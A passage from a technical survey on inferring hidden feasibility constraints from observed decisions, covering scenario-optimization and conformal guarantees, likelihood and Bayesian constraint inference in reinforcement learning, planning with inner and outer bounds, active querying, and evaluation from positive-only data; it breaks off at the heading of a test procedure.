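Four of the five decisions in the two-variable example are vertices. If the five were independent draws, the identity would suggest that a hull of four decisions misses about 80 percent of new ones. A single small sample gives only a rough estimate, but *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) proves that with many more decisions than variables, the share of vertices is close to the actual violation probability with high probability.

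How fast coverage improves depends on the shape of the feasible set. For decisions spread uniformly over a polygon with a fixed number of sides, the expected number of vertices grows no faster than log n, according to *On the Expected Complexity of Random Convex Hulls* (2011). For a disk, it grows no faster than n^(1/3), so the bound on the missed share falls in proportion to n^(−2/3), and ten times as many decisions reduce that bound by a factor of about 4.6. In high dimensions, a hull covers few new decisions, so the identity implies that nearly every decision is a vertex.

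### The cost of discarding decisions

An observer may want to leave out a few decisions because they look wrong or make the set much larger. The probability guarantee can survive this, even if the observer chooses which decisions to leave out after seeing them all. Suppose the observer discards r decisions and the final set excludes all of them. For a problem with d parameters, Margellos and colleagues give the bound:

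P(V > ε) ≤ C(r + d − 1, r) Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to r + d − 1

The sum has more terms than before, and the factor in front accounts for the different ways to choose the discarded decisions. In the box example, discarding one of the 257 decisions raises the bound on the failure probability from 0.00097 to about 0.014. Discarding five raises the bound above 1, so no guarantee remains. The observer needs 532 decisions to discard five and keep the original ε and β.

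Part of this loss comes from how the existing bound was proved. *On the Exact Feasibility of Convex Scenario Programs With Discarded Constraints* (Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, 2023) shows that the bound isn't tight and proves a better one for a procedure that removes decisions in stages, each time removing at least all those that determine the current solution.

Even when the bound holds, a faulty record that remains can still put infeasible options in the hull.

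### How quickly CoCoRL finds the best safe policy

CoCoRL builds a hull from safe policies with different goals, and Lindner and colleagues prove how quickly that hull becomes large enough for new tasks. They assume that rewards are linear in the features, that each demonstrator is exactly optimal, and that the new task's reward comes from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards. Some vertex of the true safe set is then optimal for the new task, so restricting the policy to the hull loses reward only if no demonstrator has reached that vertex.

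If a vertex is the demonstrated optimum with probability p, the chance that it is best for the new task but absent from N demonstrations is p(1 − p)ᴺ. Adding this up over all v vertices bounds the chance of losing any reward. Lindner and colleagues show that this chance is at most β when:

N ≥ ln(β/v) / ln(1 − β/v)

This probability averages over both the demonstrations and the new task, so it has no separate confidence level.

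The formula asks for far more demonstrations than the argument requires, because the proof bounds p and (1 − p)ᴺ separately. Their product is largest at p = 1/(N + 1), where it is about 1/(eN), with e ≈ 2.718. About v/(eβ) demonstrations are therefore enough. For β = 0.05:

| Vertices of the true safe set | Published formula | Bounding the product directly |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (a square) | 349 | 29 |
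| 64 (a six-dimensional box) | 9,155 | 471 |

The number of vertices remains the main obstacle, because it can grow with the number of constraints as fast as the number of facets of a hull grows with the number of points.

Ties can also prevent convergence. If every demonstrator's reward is constant along an edge of the safe set, the demonstrators may choose points in the middle of the edge and never reveal its corners. Lindner and colleagues note that a little variation in the rewards avoids this.

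They also consider demonstrators who are only noisily rational, choosing a safe policy with probability proportional to exp(bG), where G is its expected reward and b measures how strongly they favor better policies. Their formula becomes:

N ≥ ln(β/v) / ln(1 − exp(−bd/(1 − γ)))

With four features, four vertices, b = 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, this requires about 10¹⁸ demonstrations. The number rises as demonstrators become more rational, because the proof relies on the probability of the least likely policy.

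The proof also wrongly treats a lower bound on a probability density as the probability of demonstrating a particular vertex. When policies vary continuously, that probability is zero, so a finite number of noisy demonstrations will almost surely miss the vertices and lose some reward. The loss can still shrink toward zero, because the demonstrations eventually come arbitrarily close to every vertex.

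### When the guarantee no longer applies

**Dependent decisions.** Ten revisions of one patient's treatment plan aren't ten independent samples, nor are 100 synthetic plans derived from five real ones 100 independent samples. Coppola and colleagues describe a control method whose claimed guarantee was invalid for this reason, because it joined separately sampled one-step movements into long trajectories. They instead treat each complete trajectory as one sample. The basic guarantee then covers only trajectories of that length, and extending it to longer ones requires some knowledge of the system.

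**A changed population or objective.** A hull of plans from one hospital may miss many plans from another. In the two-variable example, a hull built from decisions that maximize x₁ + x₂ may cover nearly all new decisions while that objective holds. If the objective changes to x₁ − x₂, every new decision is (2, 0). The hull's options remain feasible, but its violation probability could rise to 100 percent.

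Using the estimate can itself change the distribution of decisions. If a clinic uses a learned region to filter plans, planners will start to submit different plans. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) studies problems in which the distribution depends on the decision in force. Its guarantee applies to samples drawn under that decision, so the clinic would need new data after introducing the filter.

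A decision maker who always maximizes x₁ + x₂ would choose (2, 2) every time. After 257 repetitions, the smallest box containing the decisions is that single point. It is correct to claim that this box covers at least 95 percent of future decisions, but the box doesn't show whether any other option is feasible. A low violation probability can result from repetitive decisions as well as from a large estimated set.

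### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a related guarantee based on ranks. Suppose N + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, and have no ties. The last score is then at most the kth smallest of the other N with probability k/(N + 1). The largest of 19 observed values of x₁ is therefore an upper limit that the next value satisfies with probability 95 percent.

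This probability averages over all the samples the observer might have drawn. To be 99.9 percent confident that the limit from one particular sample covers 95 percent of future values, the observer needs 135 values. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) examines the connection between the two approaches.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses ranks to learn where a robot becomes unsafe. A person watches the robot and stops it when its behavior looks unsafe. The method marks as suspect every state within distance r of a recorded stopping state, and sets r from the distances between each stopping state and its nearest neighbor. A refined version also uses distances to safe states, which reduces false alarms.

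In a simulation of a quadcopter flying among unknown obstacles, 52 percent of the original flights crashed. The refined method used 25 unsafe flights and a target miss rate of 20 percent. None of the 50 test flights with the warning system crashed, although the theorem allowed about 10 percent, on average, to crash without a warning.

The guarantee covers only the unsafe states that this policy tends to reach. Feldman and colleagues recommend starting the demonstrations from the conditions expected in use. If the robot changes its policy to avoid the suspect region, it will visit different states, and the old miss rate may no longer apply.

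Average coverage can also be high when a rule fails on the infeasible options. If only 5 percent of options are infeasible, a rule that accepts everything is right 95 percent of the time. Ovalle and colleagues therefore describe a version called Mondrian conformal prediction, which calibrates feasible and infeasible options separately and so needs labeled examples of both.

### Uses in inverse optimization

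So far, few studies have used these guarantees directly to infer hidden constraints from decisions. The closest work in inverse optimization mostly concerns unknown objectives. In *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026) assume that the feasible set is known and the objective has d unknown weights. Each observed decision adds a convex constraint on the weights, so Campi and Garatti's bound applies. They know of no earlier use of this approach in inverse optimization.

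With T decisions, d weights and confidence 1 − β, the chance that a new decision isn't optimal under the learned weights is at most 2(d + ln(1/β))/T. For 1,000 decisions, 20 weights and 90 percent confidence, this bound is about 4.5 percent. Fatemi and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the d/T rate in general.

The first guarantee has a weakness similar to that of the box. Learned weights might make every option on an edge optimal, including the decision maker's choice, without identifying that choice. Requiring the observed decision to beat every alternative by a margin fixes this and gives the same bound for predicting the exact choice. The theory covers only noise-free, independent data.

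The result is hard to extend to hidden constraints because the conditions on the unknown parameters are often nonconvex, as they are for rejected options. The number of support samples can then exceed d, though the observer can still count them after fitting.

*Conformal Inverse Optimization* (2024) also concerns the objective and builds an uncertainty set around its estimated weights. *CompCPZ* (2026), on robots that follow language instructions, comes closer to bounding a feasible set from both sides. For each calibration example, it finds the smallest adjustment that makes an inner estimate fit inside the true constraint set and an outer estimate contain it. Applying a high enough quantile of these adjustments to the estimates for a new case gives inner and outer bounds that both hold with a chosen probability. However, calibration requires the true constraint sets, which an observer who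 sees only decisions doesn't have.

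## Likelihood and Bayesian inference compared with worst-case bounds

Worst-case bounds leave an option undecided if at least one remaining candidate constraint allows it and at least one rules it out. Likelihood and Bayesian methods also use the probability of the observed decisions under each candidate, which requires a model of how the decision maker chooses among feasible options. The observer can then treat options that nobody chose as evidence, but the conclusions depend on how accurate the model is.

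### Estimating a single limit

Suppose a decision maker chooses a quantity between 0 and an unknown limit L. The observer sees ten independent decisions, the largest of which is 2, and knows that L can't exceed 10. The observer also assumes that every quantity between 0 and L is equally likely to be chosen.

The likelihood of the ten decisions is then 1/L¹⁰ if L is at least 2, and zero otherwise. It is highest at L = 2, because a larger limit spreads the probability over a wider range. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the feasible set therefore runs from 0 to 2, which is the same as the inner set.

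A Bayesian observer starts with a *prior*, which gives each possible limit a probability before the data arrive, and updates it to a *posterior*. With a flat prior, which treats all limits as equally plausible, the posterior probability that the limit exceeds t is:

P(L > t) = (2/t)⁹ for t ≥ 2

The cap of 10 changes this probability by less than one in a million. The probability falls to 5 percent at t = 2.79, so the observer can be 95 percent sure that the limit is at most 2.79. The formula also gives the probability that a particular option is feasible. For the option 2.1, that probability is 64 percent.

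| Set | Range |
|---|---|
| Inner set | 0 to 2 |
| Maximum-likelihood estimate | 0 to 2 |
| Options at least 95% likely to be feasible | 0 to 2.01 |
| Options at least 5% likely to be feasible | 0 to 2.79 |
| Outer set | 0 to 10 |

Now suppose the true limit is 5, and the decisions never exceed 2 because larger quantities cost too much. The posterior probability that the limit is 5 or more is about 1 in 3,800. More data makes the error worse. After 100 decisions with a maximum of 2, the 95 percent bound falls to 2.06. The inner and outer sets are still correct because neither depends on all feasible quantities being equally likely.

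The model can also make the observer too confident that an option is feasible. If the limit is 2 and the decision maker always takes as much as possible, all ten decisions equal 2. The posterior depends only on the largest decision, so it doesn't change and gives the infeasible option 2.01 a 96 percent chance of being feasible. An observer who knew the objective could have concluded that the limit is 2.

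### Maximum-likelihood constraint inference

For robots and people moving through a space, a more plausible model is that better trajectories are more common. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the maximum-entropy model. It gives a trajectory ξ with reward R(ξ) the probability:

P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ avoids C, and 0 otherwise

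Here C is the set of forbidden states and actions, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(βR) over all trajectories that avoid C. β measures how consistently the demonstrator picks high-reward trajectories. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the demonstrator almost always picks the best trajectory.

The observer knows the rewards, so the numerator is the same for every C that the demonstrations respect. The likelihood then depends only on Z(C). Forbidding an unvisited state removes terms from Z(C), which makes the demonstrations more likely.

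Suppose a robot can reach its goal by routes of length 2, 3 and 4. The reward is minus the length, β is 1, and all five demonstrations take the route of length 3:

| Forbidden routes | Chance that one demonstration takes route 3 | Likelihood of all five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 0.0009 |
| Route 4 | 26.9% | 0.0014 |
| Route 2 | 73.1% | 0.21 |
| Routes 2 and 4 | 100% | 1 |

The likelihood is highest when the observer forbids everything that the demonstrations didn't use. To avoid this trivial answer, Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time:

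1. Calculate what share of trajectories would touch each state, action or feature under the current constraints.
2. Among those that no demonstration touches, forbid the one with the largest share.
3. Measure how much this reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the mismatch between the predicted and demonstrated trajectories.
4. If the reduction is no more than a chosen threshold, discard the new constraint and stop. Otherwise, repeat.

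After i steps, this greedy procedure provably rules out at least 1 − (1 − 1/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best combination of i constraints would rule out, which is always more than 63 percent.

In the example, forbidding route 2 reduces the divergence by 1.09. Then forbidding route 4 reduces it by only 0.31, so route 4 stays open if the threshold is 0.5 but is closed if it is 0.1. The result is the same with one demonstration or 500, because the divergence depends only on the proportions of trajectories. The observer therefore has to choose a threshold that guards against drawing conclusions from too few demonstrations.

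Scobee and Sastry tested this on a 9 × 9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1. The inferred constraints matched true ones, but the method missed some, including a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely do anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predicted trajectories closely matched the demonstrated ones, but many inferred constraints were false.

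They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. They first learned the reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The method correctly placed an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and marked three free squares as forbidden. The missed squares were unlikely to matter on the same walk, since the inferred constraints already made people unlikely to reach them, but a robot with a different start or goal might still drive into one.

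### Posterior probabilities over constraints

Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, infer a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single answer. Each candidate in their method, BICRL, marks every state as allowed or forbidden and sets a penalty for entering forbidden states. As *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* explains, the likelihood of a demonstration is proportional to a product over its steps:

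Πₜ exp(Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ))

Q(s, a) measures how good action a is in state s under the candidate constraint, including later rewards and penalties. V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions, which makes the action probabilities add up to one. Each step has its own factor in the likelihood, so the observer can also use incomplete trajectories or isolated state-action pairs.

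A grid of 81 squares has 2⁸¹ possible sets of forbidden squares, far too many to check, so the observer samples them with a Markov chain. A typical version changes one part of the current candidate, solves the planning problem again to update Q and V, and compares the new candidate's posterior probability with the old one's. It accepts the change if the posterior probability rises, and otherwise with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old. The share of samples in which a square is forbidden then estimates the posterior probability that it is forbidden.

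With only three routes, we can calculate the posterior exactly. Suppose each route is closed with the same prior probability, independently of the others. The worst-case labels in this table assume that the demonstrations are optimal:

| Route length | Worst-case label | Probability closed, 50% prior | Probability closed, 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Certainly infeasible | 99.8% | 97% |
| 3 | Certainly feasible | 0% | 0% |
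| 4 | Undecided | 83% | 34% |

The prior makes little difference for route 2 but changes the conclusion about route 4, which also depends on β. A demonstrator who always took the shortest open route would take route 3 whether or not route 4 was open, so the probability that route 4 is closed would stay at its prior value. It rises from 50 to 83 percent only because the model gives the demonstrator some chance of taking a longer route than necessary. If the demonstrator never does this but the observer keeps β at 1, 20 demonstrations raise the probability from a prior of 10 percent to 98 percent, even though they contain no information about route 4.

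Suppose a sixth demonstration takes route 2 even though it is closed. If the model treats closed routes as impossible to take, the probability that route 2 is closed drops from 99.8 percent to zero. If the model instead penalizes a closed route as if it were five units longer, the probability drops only to 92 percent (with a 50 percent prior and route 3 known to be open). A finite penalty makes the inference less sensitive to a single violation, but "closed" then means penalized instead of impossible.

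Papadimitriou and colleagues report that BICRL infers constraints more accurately than earlier methods and leads to safer policies, including when demonstrations are suboptimal. The posterior can also guide the choice of new demonstrations or help a planner avoid states that might be forbidden. According to the survey, researchers have tested BICRL mainly in discrete state spaces, and extending it to continuous ones is an open problem.

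### Gaussian-process constraint models

For continuous constraints, *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* fits a Gaussian process to the points where demonstrations touch the constraint. The model treats values at nearby points as strongly correlated, so it can estimate the constraint at other states, with more uncertainty farther from the data.

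The assumed smoothness determines how far the information extends. Suppose options are feasible when g(x) ≤ 0, and an observer learns from a demonstration that g is 0 at x = 2 and increases there at a rate of 1. Before seeing the data, the observer assumes that g has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, and that its values at points a distance d apart have a correlation of exp(−d²/2ℓ²). The option x = 0 then has a 61 percent chance of being feasible if the length scale ℓ is 1, and a 99 percent chance if ℓ is 2. The option x = 1.5 is close enough to the data that its chance is above 99 percent in both cases.

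The 2021 work demonstrated the method on a car with a five-dimensional state, a quadrotor with a 12-dimensional state and a three-link robot arm. It reports more accurate constraints than earlier methods that required more prior knowledge. However, if the length scale is wrong, a planner that exactly meets a 95 percent safety target under the model may be much less safe in practice.

### Neural constraints with a confidence level

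*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends Scobee and Sastry's approach to continuous spaces. It replaces the list of forbidden states with a neural network that gives each state and action a feasibility score between 0 and 1. Training alternates between optimizing a policy's reward under the current constraint and updating the network to give lower scores to states the policy visits and higher scores to demonstrated states. A penalty discourages the network from forbidding everything the demonstrations didn't visit.

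A single score doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* has the network output a Beta distribution over possible scores, which lets the user set a confidence level. In its driving example, the score is the fraction of people who would judge a trajectory safe. Suppose the network's output is equivalent to nine observations in favor of a trajectory and none against. The mean of the Beta distribution is then 91 percent, but the observer can be 90 percent confident only that the fraction is at least 79 percent. With 99 supporting observations, this lower value rises to 98 percent. The method uses the lower value in place of the mean, so the constraint becomes less strict as evidence accumulates.

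The method was tested on five simulated robot tasks and two highway tasks based on recorded traffic, with 50 repetitions of each experiment. At a confidence level of 70 percent, the share of trajectories that violated the constraint fell below 30 percent on four of the five robot tasks. The exception was a pendulum task, on which all the tested methods performed poorly. On a walking task at 80 percent confidence, violations fell below 20 percent with 100, 200 or 300 expert trajectories, and the reward increased with the number of trajectories.

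These results don't verify the confidence level, which is supposed to be the probability that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one. A policy that obeys a constraint this strict never violates the true one, but a policy that obeys a looser constraint might violate the true one rarely or all the time. The violation rate could therefore be below 30 percent even if the learned constraint were too loose every time. Testing the confidence level directly would mean learning a constraint from each of many independent sets of demonstrations and counting how often it was strict enough. This test is needed because the network learns the Beta parameters by making the demonstrations likely, which doesn't ensure accurate confidence levels.

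### Methods from 2025 and 2026

The recent papers *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explore whether ordinary reward inference could simplify training by representing the constraint as part of the reward. According to the survey, this makes learning more stable but can fail on new tasks. Suppose the shortest route earns 10 but crosses a forbidden state, and a safe route earns 9. A penalty of 1.5 on the forbidden state explains why the expert takes the safe route. If the safe route earns only 8 on a new task, the agent takes the forbidden route because it earns 8.5 after the penalty, whereas an inferred constraint would still rule that route out.

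*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) trains a classifier to distinguish the states that a reward-seeking policy visits from those that experts visit. It uses the classifier to build a barrier function, which helps a controller keep a system within the estimated safe set. Papadopoulos and Vouros look for a policy that makes the demonstrated trajectories likely, and trade off caution against reward.

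Zhang and colleagues compared their method with ICSDICE, which also learns constraints from fixed data. On five simulated robot tasks, their method had 35 to 97 percent fewer violations than ICSDICE. Both methods learned the constraints from 50,000 expert transitions, and ICSDICE also used 200,000 transitions from policies that might violate them. In the four mazes described earlier, robots using the new method violated the constraint in 4 to 9 percent of time steps, compared with 14 to 21 percent for ICSDICE. Even a planner with the true map violated it in up to 6 percent of steps, because the robot sometimes cut corners while following the planned path.

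The same study shows that an estimate can be wrong in either direction. Zhang and colleagues gave ICSDICE the correct form of the limit on how far back a robot could move. The true limit was −3 on two tasks, but ICSDICE estimated −1.23 on one, which forbids safe positions, and −3.99 on the other, which allows unsafe ones. Neither estimate came with an uncertainty range. *CPED-NCBFs*, one of the newer methods covered here, does provide a confidence level.

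### Differences in assumptions, data and computing cost

| | Worst-case bounds | Maximum likelihood | Bayesian inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions about behavior** | Decisions are feasible; the outer set usually also requires them to be optimal or nearly so | How likely each feasible option is to be chosen | The same, plus a prior over constraints |
| **Unvisited states** | Undecided unless the assumptions settle them | Forbidden if the model predicts many visits, otherwise allowed | Each has a probability of being feasible |
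| **One violation** | The inner set may include infeasible options, or no candidate may fit | The method can't infer the violated constraint | The same if violations are impossible in the model; a smaller effect with finite penalties |
| **More data** | Narrows the gap only if the new decisions are informative | May improve the estimate or reinforce an error | Narrows the posterior if the candidates predict different behavior |
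| **Main computing cost** | One or two searches per option | A new planning problem for each added constraint | A new planning problem for each sampled candidate |

Computation, the last row, can decide which method is practical. A Markov chain with 10,000 steps may have to solve 10,000 planning problems, although the observer can then look up the probability for any state. To reduce this computation, Papadimitriou and colleagues also propose inferring constraints separately in parts of the space and combining the results. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) uses preferences between demonstrations, which avoids computing a new policy for every candidate. Worst-case methods that use a convex hull need only a small linear program per option, but the mixed-integer searches for robots took 16 to 27 seconds per state in the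 tests described earlier.

The main argument for using probabilities is that worst-case bounds treat all undecided options alike. In the one-variable example, 2.1 and 9 are both undecided. If the limit were 9 and all feasible quantities were equally likely, the chance that ten decisions would all be at most 2 is about 1 in 3.4 million. A planner who has to choose an option above 2 therefore has good reason to prefer 2.1 to 9.

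The main argument against likelihood and Bayesian inference is that the data may not show when the assumed model of behavior is false. Decisions spread evenly between 0 and 2 look the same whether a limit or a high cost keeps them low. More decisions made under the same conditions wouldn't help distinguish the two, but decisions made under different conditions might. For example, if the cost fell and the decisions still stopped at 2, that would suggest a limit. Worst-case bounds also depend on assumptions, but there are fewer to check. CoCoRL's hull, for instance, requires only safe demonstrations and linear limits.

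### When a credible set can replace the inner set

A *credible set* is a set that has at least a chosen posterior probability of being correct. It can replace the inner set only if there is a high probability that every option in it is feasible. This is stricter than requiring a high probability for each option separately. If 20 options depend on 20 independent limits and each option is 95 percent likely to be feasible, the chance that all of them are is only 36 percent. To build such a set, the observer can draw many constraints from the posterior, discard 5 percent of them, and keep the options that all the remaining constraints allow. If the sample is large enough, the whole set is feasible with a posterior probability of about 95 percent.

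This is a reasonable substitute when occasional errors are tolerable and the result doesn't depend much on the prior or the behavior model. An observer can check the second condition by repeating the calculation with other plausible priors and behavior models. In the Gaussian-process example, x = 1.5 passes because its probability stays above 99 percent under both length scales, while x = 0 fails because its probability ranges from 61 to 99 percent. In the route example, the conclusion that route 2 is closed passes, but any conclusion about route 4 fails.

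A credible set can't replace the inner set when the user needs every option to be feasible whenever the stated assumptions hold, even if the required probability is raised. The loss-ratio rule gives a threshold of 99.9 percent when wrongly accepting an option is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one. In the one-variable example, the credible set then ends at 2.0002, so it adds almost nothing to the inner set but still depends on the behavior model. The confidence levels of scenario theory don't require such a model, but they can't guarantee that an option is feasible either.

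Reusing the same region also makes its errors more serious. If 1,000 robots share a region with a 5 percent chance of containing unsafe states, the posterior gives a 5 percent chance that all 1,000 will have a faulty map, rather than implying that about 50 will.

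## Planning with the bounds and testing them

A planner can certify a plan if every part of it lies in the inner set, and should reject it if any part lies outside the outer set. A plan that passes through the undecided region needs more evidence, a decision by a person, or an explicit choice to accept the risk.

Checking each part of a plan separately can fail to detect that the whole plan is certainly infeasible, as with a route through both undecided cells on the grid with the U-shaped obstacle. The planner should therefore look for a single candidate constraint that allows the entire plan, and reject the plan if none exists.

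How to handle an undecided plan depends on how the planner can check its feasibility. An oncologist can judge an undecided treatment plan before the patient receives any radiation. A drone with a camera can approach an undecided area and turn back if it sees a wall. If a robot can detect obstacles only by hitting them, the planner has to weigh a possible collision against taking a detour.

### Certifying regions in advance or querying during planning

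The planner can extract certified boxes beforehand and check whether each state lies in one of them, or it can run the solver whenever it considers a new state. Chou and colleagues used the first method for the robot bartender, passing the boxes to a standard motion planner. They used the second for the arm that moved a heavy object around glassware, where planning took 2 minutes for one route and 6 minutes for another.

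Queries in the bartender test took over 200 times as long on average, so querying during planning would have been impractical there. Extracting boxes is better when queries are slow or many plans will use the same region.

A limited number of boxes may not cover the whole inner set, so a planner that relies on them can miss a certified route. To find more of these routes, the planner can query the solver about a state when no box contains it. A straight segment between two points in the same box stays inside the box, so the planner doesn't need to check the points in between.

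### Planning when no certified route exists

Chou and colleagues designed their 2020 adaptive planner for robots that must act even when no route is certain to be safe. The planner needs every constraint that fits the demonstrations, not just one. If the obstacles are made of boxes, each candidate constraint can be described by a list of edge positions. The solver finds the largest block of such lists in which every candidate satisfies the KKT conditions, removes that block from the search, and repeats until no consistent candidate remains. In this case, the search provably ends after finitely many steps, and the removed blocks together contain every consistent candidate.

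In the experiments, the planner treats these candidates as equally likely, so the probability that a route is safe is the share of candidates that allow it. Suppose a drone is to fly over a wall whose top could be anywhere between 2 and 4 meters high. Crossing at 3.5 meters then has a 75 percent chance of being safe.

The planner can look for the safest route or for the route with the lowest ratio of cost to probability of safety. If crossing at 4 meters has a cost of 10 and a safety probability of 1, and crossing at 3.5 meters has a cost of 7 and a safety probability of 0.75, the ratios are 10 and about 9.3. A planner minimizing the ratio would therefore choose the lower route.

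Each sensor reading during the flight removes candidates. If the drone hits the wall at 3.5 meters, the top of the wall must be higher, and the planner chooses a new route using the remaining candidates. A robot arm may detect contact without identifying which part of the arm touched something. The planner then keeps every candidate that makes at least one of the possible contact points unsafe. If no candidate fits the readings, the planner adds another box to the model.

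The planner continues until the robot reaches its goal, so Chou and colleagues compared violations and costs instead of success rates. Lower numbers are better in all three tests:

| Test | Measure | Adaptive planner | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with a payload of unknown weight | Average violations per flight | 0.54 | 1.30 when planning for a sample of candidates; 9.10 when avoiding only certainly unsafe states |
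| Arm near a storage rack | Joint movement in radians | 8.19 | 18.24 without demonstrations or the box assumption; 143.31 when assuming every untested movement is safe |
| Quadrotor in a maze | Control cost | 1.28 | 6.29 for a guaranteed-safe route; 5.51 when assuming unknown space is free |

In the payload test, the time limit ruled out every route that would have satisfied all the candidates. The planner's first route satisfied 69 percent of them, so about 31 percent of flights should involve at least one violation. The violation frequencies in 500,000 simulated trials closely matched the predictions. However, the trials drew the true constraint from the planner's own set of equally likely candidates, so they confirm the calculation but don't test whether real obstacles follow that distribution. If large obstacles are more common in reality than among the candidates, violations will be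 more frequent than predicted.

The arm hit a box that the model didn't include. No single obstacle could explain both the demonstrations and the contact, so the planner added a second obstacle and found a way around. The alternative with a cost of 18.24 used neither the demonstrations nor the box assumption, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

The arm test was also slow. Finding the candidates took 20 minutes and planning took 5 to 20 minutes. Processing one contact with 300 possible contact points took 30 minutes, whereas a laser scan with 30,000 points in the maze took 1.4 seconds. The scan shows whether each point is safe, but the contact is consistent with many combinations of safe and unsafe points.

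In the maze, the quadrotor could enter an undecided area only if it could see the area beforehand and still brake in time. A wrong guess could therefore cause a detour but, under the planner's simplified model of the dynamics, not a collision. This is the best setting for using the undecided region, because the robot can check an area before taking the risk of entering it.

### Choosing the next query

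A good query shrinks the undecided region whatever the answer. In the two-variable example, an area of 6.5 is undecided. Suppose the observer can ask the decision maker whether one new option is feasible. A "yes" enlarges the convex hull, and a "no" removes the option's exclusion region from the outer set:

| Option | Reduction in undecided area if feasible | Reduction if infeasible |
|---|---|---|
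| (3, 1) | 0.50 | 0 |
| (2.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| (2.5, 0.75) | 0.375 | 0.675 |
| (2.5, 1) | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Of these four, (2.5, 0.75) guarantees the largest reduction. The true answer is "no," which lowers the undecided area to about 5.8. If the decision maker also gives the reason, that x₁ can't exceed 2, the undecided area falls to 4.5, so asking for the reason is worthwhile.

Har-Peled, Jones and Rahul (2019), in *Active Learning a Convex Body in Low Dimensions*, assume that every "no" comes with such a reason, in the form of a line that separates the option from the feasible set. Their algorithm classifies a given list of points in the plane:

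1. Draw a line that touches the current hull and has as many unclassified points as possible on its far side.
2. Ask about a central point of that group, chosen so that any line through it leaves at least a third of the group on each side.
3. If the answer is "no," mark all points beyond the separating line as infeasible, which settles at least a third of the group.
4. If the answer is "yes," add the central point to the hull and mark the points that the hull now covers as feasible.

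For n points scattered at random in a square, the number of queries grows no faster than n^(1/3) log n. If the points lie on a circle, the algorithm may have to query every point.

Shrinking the undecided region isn't always the best aim, since much of it may not affect the plan. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) describes how to choose questions that help a robot find a permitted plan or prove that none exists. Suppose a robot can reach a switch by two routes. One route dirties carpets A and B, and the other dirties A and C. There is a 50 percent chance that the user permits dirtying A, and a 60 percent chance each for B and C.

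Asking about A first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a "no" rules out both routes. A robot that focuses on the most likely route, and asks first for the permission on it that is most likely to be granted, starts with B or C and averages 2.24 questions.

Zhang and colleagues find such questions by scoring each candidate on its expected progress toward both possible conclusions. In simulated rooms with up to 14 carpets, this method required nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. Computing the best strategy took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, far longer than computing the scores. The method assumes that the permissions are independent and that the robot knows their probabilities.

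If the robot already has a permitted plan, it can ask about changes that would allow a better one. Zhang, Durfee and Singh treat this case in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, for a robot that changes only what the user has explicitly permitted.

### Why accepted decisions can't reveal an oversized inner set

If the labels are correct, all accepted decisions are feasible. A test that uses only accepted decisions therefore cannot detect infeasible options that an inner set wrongly includes.

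The two-variable example shows how misleading such a test can be. Consider all options that meet the known constraints and have both quantities between 0 and 4. The feasible ones have an area of 3.5 and the infeasible ones an area of 12. The table shows how three estimates label them:

| Estimate | Feasible area: certified / undecided / excluded | Infeasible area: certified / undecided / excluded |
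|---|---|---|
| Correct data and assumptions | 1 / 2.5 / 0 | 0 / 4 / 8 |
| (2, 1) recorded as (2.4, 1) | 1 / 2.5 / 0 | 0.2 / 3.8 / 8 |
| False assumption of a single hidden limit | 3.5 / 0 / 0 | 4 / 0 / 8 |

The estimate based on the false assumption would look best in a test on accepted decisions, because it certifies all of them and leaves nothing undecided. However, more than half of the area it certifies is infeasible.

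Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, show what information is missing. Let T be the share of feasible options that an estimate certifies, and F the share of infeasible options that it certifies. Suppose the analyst also draws random options without labels. If a share α of them is feasible and the estimate certifies a share U, then:

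U = αT + (1 − α)F, so F = (U − αT)/(1 − α)

With the single hidden limit, T is 1, U is 7.5/15.5 and α is 3.5/15.5, which gives an error rate F of 1/3. The analyst can measure U without labels but doesn't know α. Guessing 40 percent for α would give an error rate of only 14 percent.

*Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015) likewise reduces the problem to estimating α, assuming that the known positives are a random sample of all positives. Accepted decisions are rarely such a sample, because people choose options that serve their goals. Held-out decisions may then give a wrong value for T as well.

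### A test procedure

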